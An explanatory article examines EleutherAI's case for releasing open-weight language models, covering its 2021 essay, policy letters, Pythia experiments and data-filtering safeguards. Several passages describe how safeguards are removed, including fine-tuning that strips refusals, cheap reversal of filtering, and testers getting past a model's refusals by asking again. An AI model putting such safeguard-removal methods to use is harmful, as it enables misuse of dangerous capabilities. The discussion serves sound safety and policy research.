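# EleutherAI's public case for releasing open-weight models

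## EleutherAI and the texts in which it argued for open release

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download. Volunteers started it in 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had kept on its own servers. Critics objected that releasing a powerful model would also make it available to people who wanted to misuse it. EleutherAI argued in 2021 that release does more good than harm, mainly because it lets outsiders do safety research, and it has since made similar arguments to European and American lawmakers.

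### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in a long list of numbers called weights, which determine its output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over billions of words, until the predictions are good. Researchers also call the weights parameters and measure a model's size by counting them. The code that runs a model is comparatively short and much the same from one model to the next, so anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Six billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

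The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders send text in and get text back, usually through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training data, the code and often checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classed Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as open-weight, and EleutherAI's Pythia among the few models released with data and code as well. Lambert used "open source" only for fully open releases and treated openness as a spectrum, since a company like Nvidia publishes much but not all of its training data. EleutherAI also mostly writes "open source", and usually means a fully open release.

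Anyone who has the weights can also keep training the model, which is called fine-tuning and costs far less than training from scratch. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 post about safeguards for open-weight models, describes training each model on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), then trying to break its safeguards by fine-tuning on 300 million, about 0.05% as many. A hospital or a small company can use fine-tuning to adapt a model to its own work, but users can also use it to remove safeguards, such as the refusals of dangerous requests that developers commonly train into chat models. EleutherAI noted in the same post that people sometimes remove these refusals by accident while fine-tuning for some harmless purpose.

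A company that runs a closed model can monitor misuse, cut off a user, patch a flaw or shut the model down. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, and EleutherAI counts over 100 million downloads of its models. A developer can quickly reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model, but not a mistaken decision to release one. Releasing a model therefore means taking a risk on what people will be able to do with it years later, with cheaper hardware and better fine-tuning methods.

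### From a chat server to an institute

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but kept the weights private and sold access through an API. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a server on Discord, a group-chat platform, for people who wanted to replicate the model in the open. In a post for its first birthday, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the project began with a half-joking exchange on someone else's server, a generous allowance of Google's AI chips left over from Leahy's earlier work on GPT-2, and a pandemic that had left everyone with little else to do. The founders did not expect to get very far. They first called the project LibreAI, then renamed it after the ancient Greek word for liberty.

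EleutherAI was making a safety case for open release before it released its first language model, though safety was probably not its only motive. In its birthday post, the group wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation", though the same post also described a tinkering project for bored nerds. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, a paper by members of the group, recalled a wish that such models be open to public use, study and scrutiny, so that their dangers would not stay hidden. An interview Leahy gave to VentureBeat in early 2021, before the group had released any language models, is better evidence than either recollection. Leahy already made both parts of the later argument, saying that convincing machine-written text would get cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that the most the group could do was to give academics and others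 with little money something to study, and do its own "safety-focused research".

EleutherAI started with the data because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text either. It published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, on New Year's Day 2021. The next day it announced that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would provide the hardware for a GPT-3-size model. In return, EleutherAI would prominently thank CoreWeave, make a smaller, easier-to-run version, and publish the weights.

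The first two models, both named GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI considered them practice and left them in storage for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. It was surprised by how many people were interested in them. GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June 2021 and performed about as well as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, came out in early 2022.

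In a later statement to the US Senate, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman said that three of these models had each been the largest open source language model in the world. Phang and colleagues had made a narrower claim, which covered only English-language models of GPT-3's general design. They also excluded Megatron-LM, an 11-billion-parameter model, saying it performed worse than much smaller ones. According to them, only GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public English-language model of any design.

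The largest model in the series was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Leahy had predicted in The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* that the full-size copy could be ready as early as August, but a worldwide chip shortage hindered the work. EleutherAI thus wrote its best-known defence of release for a model considerably larger than any in the series.

For its first two and a half years the group had no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who said they belonged to EleutherAI did. In early 2023 it incorporated as a non-profit research institute, with Stella Biderman as its executive director. By then Leahy and Black had started Conjecture, a company that chose to keep its models closed by default.

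In late November 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. They build shared tools and openly licensed training data, study how models learn, and work on safety. The safety work includes safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, research on deception and flattery by models, and a programme on safer pretraining run with FAR.AI, another research organisation. EleutherAI says it changed focus because other developers were releasing large models, so it could spend less effort on supplying them and more on the questions they raised. The shortage of public weights that brought the volunteers together in 2020 is over, but complete releases, with data and checkpoints, are still uncommon.

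### The essay of 2021

EleutherAI published *Why Release a Large Language Model?* in the first half of its busiest year, at some point before the birthday post of July 2021. It was then best known for the plan to build a GPT-3-size model and give it away, and people had objected many times on safety grounds. EleutherAI called their concerns reasonable and the question a real trade-off. It described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, perhaps the most important. It was nonetheless "by now quite certain" that building and releasing the model would be "net good for society", and it gave three numbered reasons:

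1. Some important safety research, above all the study of what goes on inside a model, requires the weights of a large one, and researchers should do that work before models become truly dangerous.
2. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build, and anyone with enough money could now build one.
3. Language models are only the latest tool for misleading the public, so limiting access to them leaves the underlying weakness unrepaired.

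Only the first of these reasons, the claim about research, names a benefit. If the other two are right, a release does little harm and secrecy does little good, but that gives nobody a reason to spend months training a model. The case for release therefore depends mostly on the claim about research. The second reason depends on what people who write about AI policy now call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow.

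EleutherAI also said it would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might be capable of. This limit fits EleutherAI's argument that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to publish because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. That reasoning applies only to models roughly as capable as those already in use, so it cannot show that the first model of a new size is safe. But EleutherAI did not say where between 175 billion and a quadrillion parameters release should stop, or how to decide. This hardly mattered in 2021 for a group with donated computing power, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to apply the argument to the far more capable open-weight models of 2026.

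EleutherAI also warned readers not to take the essay as a full account of what its various members believed, a warning that mattered because anyone could join the group. A year later, Phang and colleagues cited the essay as an example of the serious thought EleutherAI gave its major releases. They conceded, however, that the group worked in public by default and could not apply the same scrutiny to every conversation on its server. It relied on community norms for those conversations.

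### Later texts and their audiences

EleutherAI wrote the essay for people who already followed the field. In 2023 it turned to lawmakers, often jointly with other organisations. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, and a recent draft exempted open source AI, except for general-purpose models. Eight organisations, including EleutherAI, GitHub and Wikimedia, objected in Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), addressed to the members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill. After the Parliament adopted its negotiating position, six of the eight issued a longer position paper, Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023).

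Biderman submitted the Senate statement for the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held with outside experts. The *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) dates the session, which was on innovation, to 24 October 2023. Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, took part in it. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, asked the public what the government should do about powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA took comments until 27 March, and EleutherAI submitted one of the 362 counted in Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

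In the 2025 research post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI accepted that the usual safeguards fail once a model's weights are public. It proposed filtering pretraining data, which means removing text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it, but asked nothing of any government. The paper behind the post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is dated 8 August. In November, EleutherAI joined more than forty organisations in signing Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025), a plea for European "digital sovereignty" that mentions safety only briefly.

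A joint letter is weaker evidence of EleutherAI's own views than the essay or Biderman's statement, because it shows only what EleutherAI was willing to sign. EleutherAI has published few texts in its own name, and as of May 2026 its blog had two posts in the policy category.

| Date | Text | Audience | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2021 | Essay by EleutherAI | Researchers and critics of the GPT-3 replication | Releasing a GPT-3-like model is good on balance because it makes safety research possible |
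| 14 April 2023 | Joint letter, on the site of Open Future | European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act | Open source general-purpose models should be exempt unless their use is commercial or high-risk |
| 26 July 2023 | Joint position paper, on the site of Open Future | EU institutions negotiating the final law | Duties should be proportionate and should take account of open development |
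| 24 October 2023 | Senate statement by Biderman | US senators | Open research serves innovation and safety and needs public funding |
| By 27 March 2024 | Comment to the NTIA, in the summary by the Open Source Initiative | US Commerce Department | Restrictions on open-weight models cost a lot and bring comparatively little benefit |
| August 2025 | *Deep Ignorance* post by EleutherAI | AI researchers and developers | Filtering the training data gives open-weight models a safeguard that resists fine-tuning |
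| 13 November 2025 | Joint letter, on the site of the Open Source Initiative | Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen | Europe should fund and buy open source AI to reduce its dependence on others |

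## Whether safety research needs released weights

EleutherAI's first reason for release was that outsiders cannot do some important safety research without a large model's weights. The argument has five steps:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to transform society may be scaled-up transformers (the design behind GPT-3) with no radically new idea in them.
2. Some properties worth studying appear only in large models. EleutherAI's example was few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt.
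3. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, requires the weights themselves.
4. Models of GPT-3's size are safe enough to study now.
5. So releasing such a model lets researchers with little money do safety work before more dangerous models arrive.

Most of these claims are empirical. The claim about transformers was a forecast, and later events have supported it. O'Brien and colleagues report that by 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had each warned that their language models might be able, or nearly able, to give novices real help with dangerous biology. Researchers can check whether a property appears only at scale by training models of several sizes. The evidence that GPT-3 was safe enough was that people had used it and no catastrophe had followed. The claim about interpretability is closer to a matter of definition, because an API normally returns only text,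 and nobody can reconstruct a network's internal computations from that.

The argument has two weaknesses even if its factual claims are all true. First, it shows that someone outside the company needs the weights, but not that everyone should have them. Second, its claim about scale is in tension with its claim about safety. If the properties that make a future model dangerous appear only in very large models, a model small enough to release safely may not have them.

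### What outsiders could learn from Pythia

EleutherAI's best evidence that release helps research is Pythia, a family of models it built for study rather than performance. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, they trained every model on the same text in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. They published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models and a tool that reconstructs the exact training data used at each step. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo, the next best of the public model families they compared, had 30 checkpoints and no consistent training order.

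One of their experiments examined memorization, where a language model can repeat some training passages word for word. This is a problem if a passage contains private details. Several of the researchers expected a model to memorize more text from late in training, since it would have had less time to process it. If they were right, a developer could protect sensitive passages by moving them to the start of training.

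To test this, they took the first 64 tokens of every sequence in the training data. They gave the model the first 32, and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Then they arranged the results in the order of training. If position makes no difference, memorized sequences should turn up at a constant average rate, and the number *n* in each batch should follow a Poisson distribution:

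P(*n*) = λⁿe^(−λ) / *n*!

Here λ is the average number of memorized sequences per batch. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this distribution very closely, so moving a passage earlier or later in training does little to prevent the model from memorizing it.

No outsider could have run the memorization experiment on a closed model. An API is enough to check whether a model repeats a passage, but the experiment also required knowing what text the model was trained on and when. Developers of closed models rarely disclose this, and most developers of open-weight models don't either. The result is therefore a better argument for fully open release than for publishing weights alone.

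Another Pythia experiment did need the weights. The researchers repeated the last 7% of training from checkpoints, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes in a test of matching pronouns to occupations, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change. Comparing two models from different developers could not have shown this, since they would differ in many other ways.

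Pythia also supports the claim that some properties appear only in larger models. After about 45% of training, accuracy on a task began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. Smaller models mostly did not show this pattern.

These findings about privacy and bias are useful but have little direct bearing on catastrophic risk. Pythia shows that outsiders with full access to a model can run controlled experiments on how it acquires a behaviour. Someone worried about deception or dangerous knowledge would want to run the same kind of experiment.

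### Whether the weights have to be public

A developer could get many of these benefits by lending its weights and data to selected researchers under contract. It would know who had copies and could stop lending if the model proved more dangerous than expected.

EleutherAI came closest to a reply in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on its 20-billion-parameter model. The paper calls it curious that people who opposed release wanted to keep language models from others but did not propose giving them up themselves. It argues that companies and governments rich enough to train such models are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them. That may be a good reason to distrust a world in which only developers have the models, but it does little to rule out lending them to a few hundred university researchers.

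The same paper argues more convincingly that companies' restrictions on access make meaningful independent evaluation impossible. A company that chooses who studies its models can exclude its harshest critics, and a student without contacts may never get access. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, which would remove part of the problem. So the objection succeeds against the claim that safety research *requires* public release, but not against the weaker claim that public release lets many more people do the research and that nobody can stop them from publishing an unwelcome result.

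There are also options between lending and publishing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses staged deployment, in which a developer starts with partial access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding on a full release. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met that May to discuss how third parties could produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. One method on the programme was the zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such methods suit an auditor with a definite claim to check, but they would probably help less with interpretability, where researchers often do not know in advance what they are looking for.

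Even with public weights, findings from the models EleutherAI could afford to train may not apply well to the models that matter most for safety. Black and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-NeoX-20B was not itself the system that needed to be made safe, but they hoped it could serve as a public platform for experiments "whose results might generalize to crucial future work".

Sometimes results do not generalize even within one family of models. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer could use a small Pythia model to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. Of the passages that the largest model memorized, the 70-million-parameter model had memorized only 20%, the 1.4-billion-parameter model 55%, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 80%. Early checkpoints of the largest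 model were little better as predictors. One taken about 16% of the way through training had memorized only half of the early passages that the finished model would reproduce. A developer who tested for leaks on a small model or an early checkpoint would therefore miss many of them.

This is a problem for researchers who hope to predict a large model's behaviour by studying a small one. It is less of a problem for studies of how a property changes with size, which Pythia's eight model sizes were meant to support. Researchers also no longer depend on EleutherAI for large models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only six to twelve months, and note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research on near-frontier models possible. But most of these larger models come without the data and checkpoints that the Pythia experiments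 relied on, so outsiders must usually choose between a model close to the frontier and one whose training they can examine.

Open research can also help people who want to build more powerful models. Black and colleagues conceded this but argued that their own release would have little effect, because the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities already had stronger models and the most valuable knowledge, that scaling up works, was already public. They warned that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". It is reasonable for a group well behind the frontier, but a company releasing one of the world's best models could not use it. Even for a group like theirs, some spillover is hard to avoid. While training Pythia, for example, Biderman and colleagues found that small models tolerate much larger batches of text than people had assumed, which let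 them use more chips at once and finish up to ten times sooner. That finding is useful to anyone who trains models, whatever their purpose.

### Safeguards that users can train away

Misuse is a more serious problem for EleutherAI than any of these, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone keep its safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

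EleutherAI accepts the objection about refusal training, since a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge needed to answer. In the *Deep Ignorance* post, O'Brien and colleagues argued that developers of open models had borrowed safeguards designed for APIs and needed ones designed for open models. They proposed filtering pretraining data because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can give little help with it, even if it never refuses.

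O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage filter. The first stage checks each document against a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Documents containing at least two of the terms go to a small classifier that distinguishes worrying text from ordinary biology. Checking for terms takes little computing, and over 90% of documents pass without needing the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

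The researchers mostly used the first stage, the word list, alone. Their strong filter dropped every document that the list caught, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller, more specialised set for the end of training. The weak filter was the same except that the classifier reviewed the smaller set, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

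The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their data, so the researchers could attribute differences in the results to the filter. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge relevant to biological weapons, whose questions are themselves fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing blindly among the four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

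The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended. Circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects, lowered scores slightly more. The researchers saw no clear loss of ability outside biology.

The models differed more when the researchers tried to undo the safeguards by training the models further on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some knowledge of dangerous biology but still knew less than the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Circuit breaking, one of those added safeguards, failed even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia text, which had no effect on what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology.

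It is harder to judge how much protection this gives in practice. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand for little more money. They hope the scarcity of good data will limit attackers, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That cost would hinder an amateur somewhat, but a state or a well-funded group much less.

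The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance, but with the relevant abstract in the prompt they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. The researchers observe that someone who can find the information to paste in could also read it without a model. This is a fair point about simple facts, but less so about a long technical literature that a capable model could explain and connect.

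Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge but poorly for general tendencies. Removing toxic text, for example, does not reliably produce a model that resists toxic prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request can emerge without specific knowledge. If they are right, filtering guards against some kinds of misuse but not against a model that deceives its users. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot repair models that people have already downloaded.

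### Later work on filtering

Several groups took up the idea in 2026, with mixed results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This did less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology, and it worked better as models grew. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The trend is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards.

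In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined data filtering with adjustments, made at regular intervals during training, that worsened the model's ability to predict medical documents. The study then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the adjusted model needed 20 times as many tokens as one with filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed only three times as many, so this method too was more effective in the larger model.

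In absolute terms, however, the suppressed model needed only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data, and the model that was only filtered needed 100,000. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but that paper tested models on exam questions rather than on predicting the text of medical papers, and its models differed in size and subject. Claims of tamper resistance are hard to compare until researchers agree on what counts as breaking a safeguard.

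Filtering looks weaker when the cost of undoing it is measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left other abilities largely intact. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost no more than about $80 in computing time.

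They also estimated that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost an attacker who already had suitable data less than $100. That estimate is rough because it is based on the cost of the training run that O'Brien and colleagues tried, which left their filtered models still behind the unfiltered one. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, computing costs would deter very few people. The protection would have to come from the difficulty of getting the data and the attacker's lack of skill.

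In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in a small set of runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models that the filtered model's advantage could disappear. Keeping dangerous text out of training therefore does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. EleutherAI had published the models and invited outsiders to look for weaknesses of this kind. The study is a good example of the research that public weights allow, even though its result weakens EleutherAI's answer to misuse.

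Casper and colleagues surveyed the wider field in March 2026 and listed 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracking what happens to a model after release. They judged the evidence on filtering training data mixed. Filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of risky biology in some studies, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking skills without losing the closely related skills of defending computers. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that burdensome.

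Secrecy makes these results harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues complain that some companies report filtering their data for safety, but none describes its methods, how much it removed or what effect this had. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a filter failed because the idea is flawed or because someone applied it badly. Casper and colleagues likewise call for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Even EleutherAI's researchers withheld their dataset of filtered text out of caution, though they released their models and code.

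Researchers who want to try something better also need computing power, which open weights do not provide. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models, a few weeks after releasing models of its own. The Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, which EleutherAI runs with FAR.AI, is also meant for the wider community.

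## Whether withholding weights prevents harm

With its second and third reasons for release, EleutherAI argued that withholding a model's weights prevents very little harm. In the 2021 essay, it claimed that GPT-3's secret was already out and that the people most able to do damage would build their own models anyway. At the time, people worried most about a flood of machine-written propaganda.

### Two figures of 99%

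The essay claims that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published the paper. EleutherAI cites OpenAI's own estimate that it had a lead of about six months, at best, over anyone who tried to replicate its work.

EleutherAI also thought the harm from such technologies was probably heavy-tailed, with a few extreme cases accounting for most of the total. It guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the damage, and assumed that these actors had so much money that nobody could keep the technology from them.

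EleutherAI gave no data for either figure, and both are best read as "nearly all". Some invented numbers show how the claim about people works. Suppose language models cause 100 units of harm a year, 99 of them from actors who can build their own model and 1 from everyone else. Releasing a model leaves the 99 units unchanged. If *k* is the factor by which it multiplies everyone else's harm, then:

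harm after release = 99 + 1 × *k*

If release doubles everyone else's harm, the total rises from 100 to 101, and a tenfold increase brings it to only 109. A small *k* was a reasonable guess for GPT-3, because someone who wanted propaganda could already hire people to write it.

The argument fails once a model lets a poorly funded actor cause mass harm. With a *k* of 1,000, the total rises from 100 to 1,099. A model that could guide a few people through making a pandemic virus might have an effect this large, since small groups have so far done very little harm that way. The split of 99 to 1 describes what people can do with existing tools, and a dangerous enough model would change it. Money and willingness to do harm also don't always go together. A government that can afford its own model usually has strong reasons not to start a pandemic, while a small apocalyptic group may have none.

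### How long it took to copy GPT-3

EleutherAI's claim about replication is more plausible for companies than for everyone else. EleutherAI wrote that if "a bunch of random volunteers on the internet" could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could. The volunteers never built one that large. The first comparable model whose weights outsiders could obtain was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. Training it took computing power worth roughly $6 million. A large company or a government can easily pay that, but a small criminal group probably can't.

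OpenAI's published work did help EleutherAI. The group based many of GPT-NeoX-20B's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the weights change) on GPT-3's, because it could not afford to search for good ones itself. This probably saved about two weeks, though plausibly anywhere from zero to six. For someone copying GPT-3 at full size, the published settings would have saved perhaps 8% of the computing cost, or about $440,000, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

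What OpenAI withheld delayed EleutherAI more than it delayed Meta. With GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would probably have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier (plausibly one to six months). The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed it by about another four weeks (one to ten). Meta had more engineers and more experience, so the code would have saved it only about two weeks on OPT-175B (one to six). These estimates are informed guesses, and the delays to GPT-NeoX-20B were longer partly because most of the people who worked on it did so part-time.

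On these estimates, secrecy about code and data delays a capable team by weeks or months. That supports EleutherAI's argument about rich actors. It doesn't confirm the 99% figure, because nobody has measured how much it helped to know that scaling works, or how much harm a delay prevents. Withholding the weights made a much bigger difference to people who could never have trained such a model, because they had to wait about two years for someone to release one.

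### Photoshop and security theatre

EleutherAI compared language models to a "Photoshop for text". Society neither banned Photoshop nor restricted research on faked images, and EleutherAI thought it should treat fake text the same way, by studying the attacks and developing countermeasures. It said the alarm over language models had many features of security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but protect little. In its view, a large company loses almost nothing by putting its model behind a paid API and calling this a contribution to safety, while cheap troll farms and social-media algorithms that spread disinformation get too little attention.

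Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, had already criticised the comparison in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a 2019 article in The Gradient about GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. He pointed out that people tell each other things mainly in words, and that pictures mostly illustrate what the words claim. If anyone could produce endless convincing comments for free, websites might have to verify that every user was human, or readers might trust only people they already knew, and he disliked both outcomes. But he conceded that the companies and governments with the most to gain could build their own model, and that a copy would probably be online within months. He hoped that withholding the model would give lawmakers time to respond. He and EleutherAI largely agreed that secrecy could not last, but disagreed about whether a delay was worthwhile.

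Biderman made the charge of security theatre more sharply in her 2023 Senate statement, saying that the filters on popular commercial models were "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe" and that users could subvert them very easily. If so, releasing a model's weights adds less risk, because the closed version offered little protection.

But a company that keeps its weights can still repair a bad filter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's report on tests of models' hacking skills, describes a weak safeguard built into an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Because the weights are already public, DeepSeek can only train its next model to refuse more firmly.

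### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk, the idea behind EleutherAI's second reason, into a method. Biderman and Aviya Skowron, both of EleutherAI, were among the co-authors. They compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search, and set out six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

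1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

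Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the studies could still be right, but had not shown that open models made misuse worse.

They then worked through two cases themselves, starting with the use of models to find security holes in software. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. They stated that this judgment assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improved models would not strongly favour attackers over defenders.

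The other case was fake sexual images of real people, where the marginal risk was considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but it took some skill. One person can fine-tune an open image generator on pictures of a particular woman and share the result for anyone to use. Many of these generators run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can recall them. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to target the models fine-tuned for this purpose and the images themselves.

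This case weakens two of EleutherAI's arguments. Photoshop was a poor comparison even for pictures, because making them easy to produce greatly increased the harm. Much of that harm also comes from ordinary people who target someone they know and who could not have trained an image generator themselves. A few rich and exceptionally dangerous actors are not its main source.

On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet, and two studies had found that a language model did not significantly improve access to that information. They also suspected that finding information was not the hard part of an attack.

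The framework was not presented as a complete way to decide on a release. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If each developer compares its model with those already available to download, ten successive releases can each add very little risk while the total grows a great deal. Comparing with closed models avoids this problem, but then the result depends on how good the closed models' safeguards are, which outsiders can't easily check.

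### Leahy and Greenblatt on when to stop

Connor Leahy changed his practice but still accepted the essay's argument. Conjecture, the company he helped to start, had a rule of keeping its models closed but allowed exceptions, while EleutherAI continued to release its work. In 2022 Leahy said he still thought the main danger was people knowing that large language models were possible and that scaling worked. He also still expected access to weights to help safety research more than it would speed up dangerous progress. But he wanted Conjecture to consider the long-term effects of each result before publishing it, because afterwards it could only try to limit the damage. He denied that EleutherAI had ever had a policy of releasing everything.

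The two positions are compatible, because EleutherAI was copying something that OpenAI had already announced, while a company doing original research may be the first to show that something is possible. If showing this causes more than 99% of the damage, as the essay claimed of GPT-3, such a company has a strong reason to keep its work secret. EleutherAI's second reason therefore favours openness only for groups copying work that has already been announced.

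Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, narrowly favored releasing weights even though he thought it could do enormous harm. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

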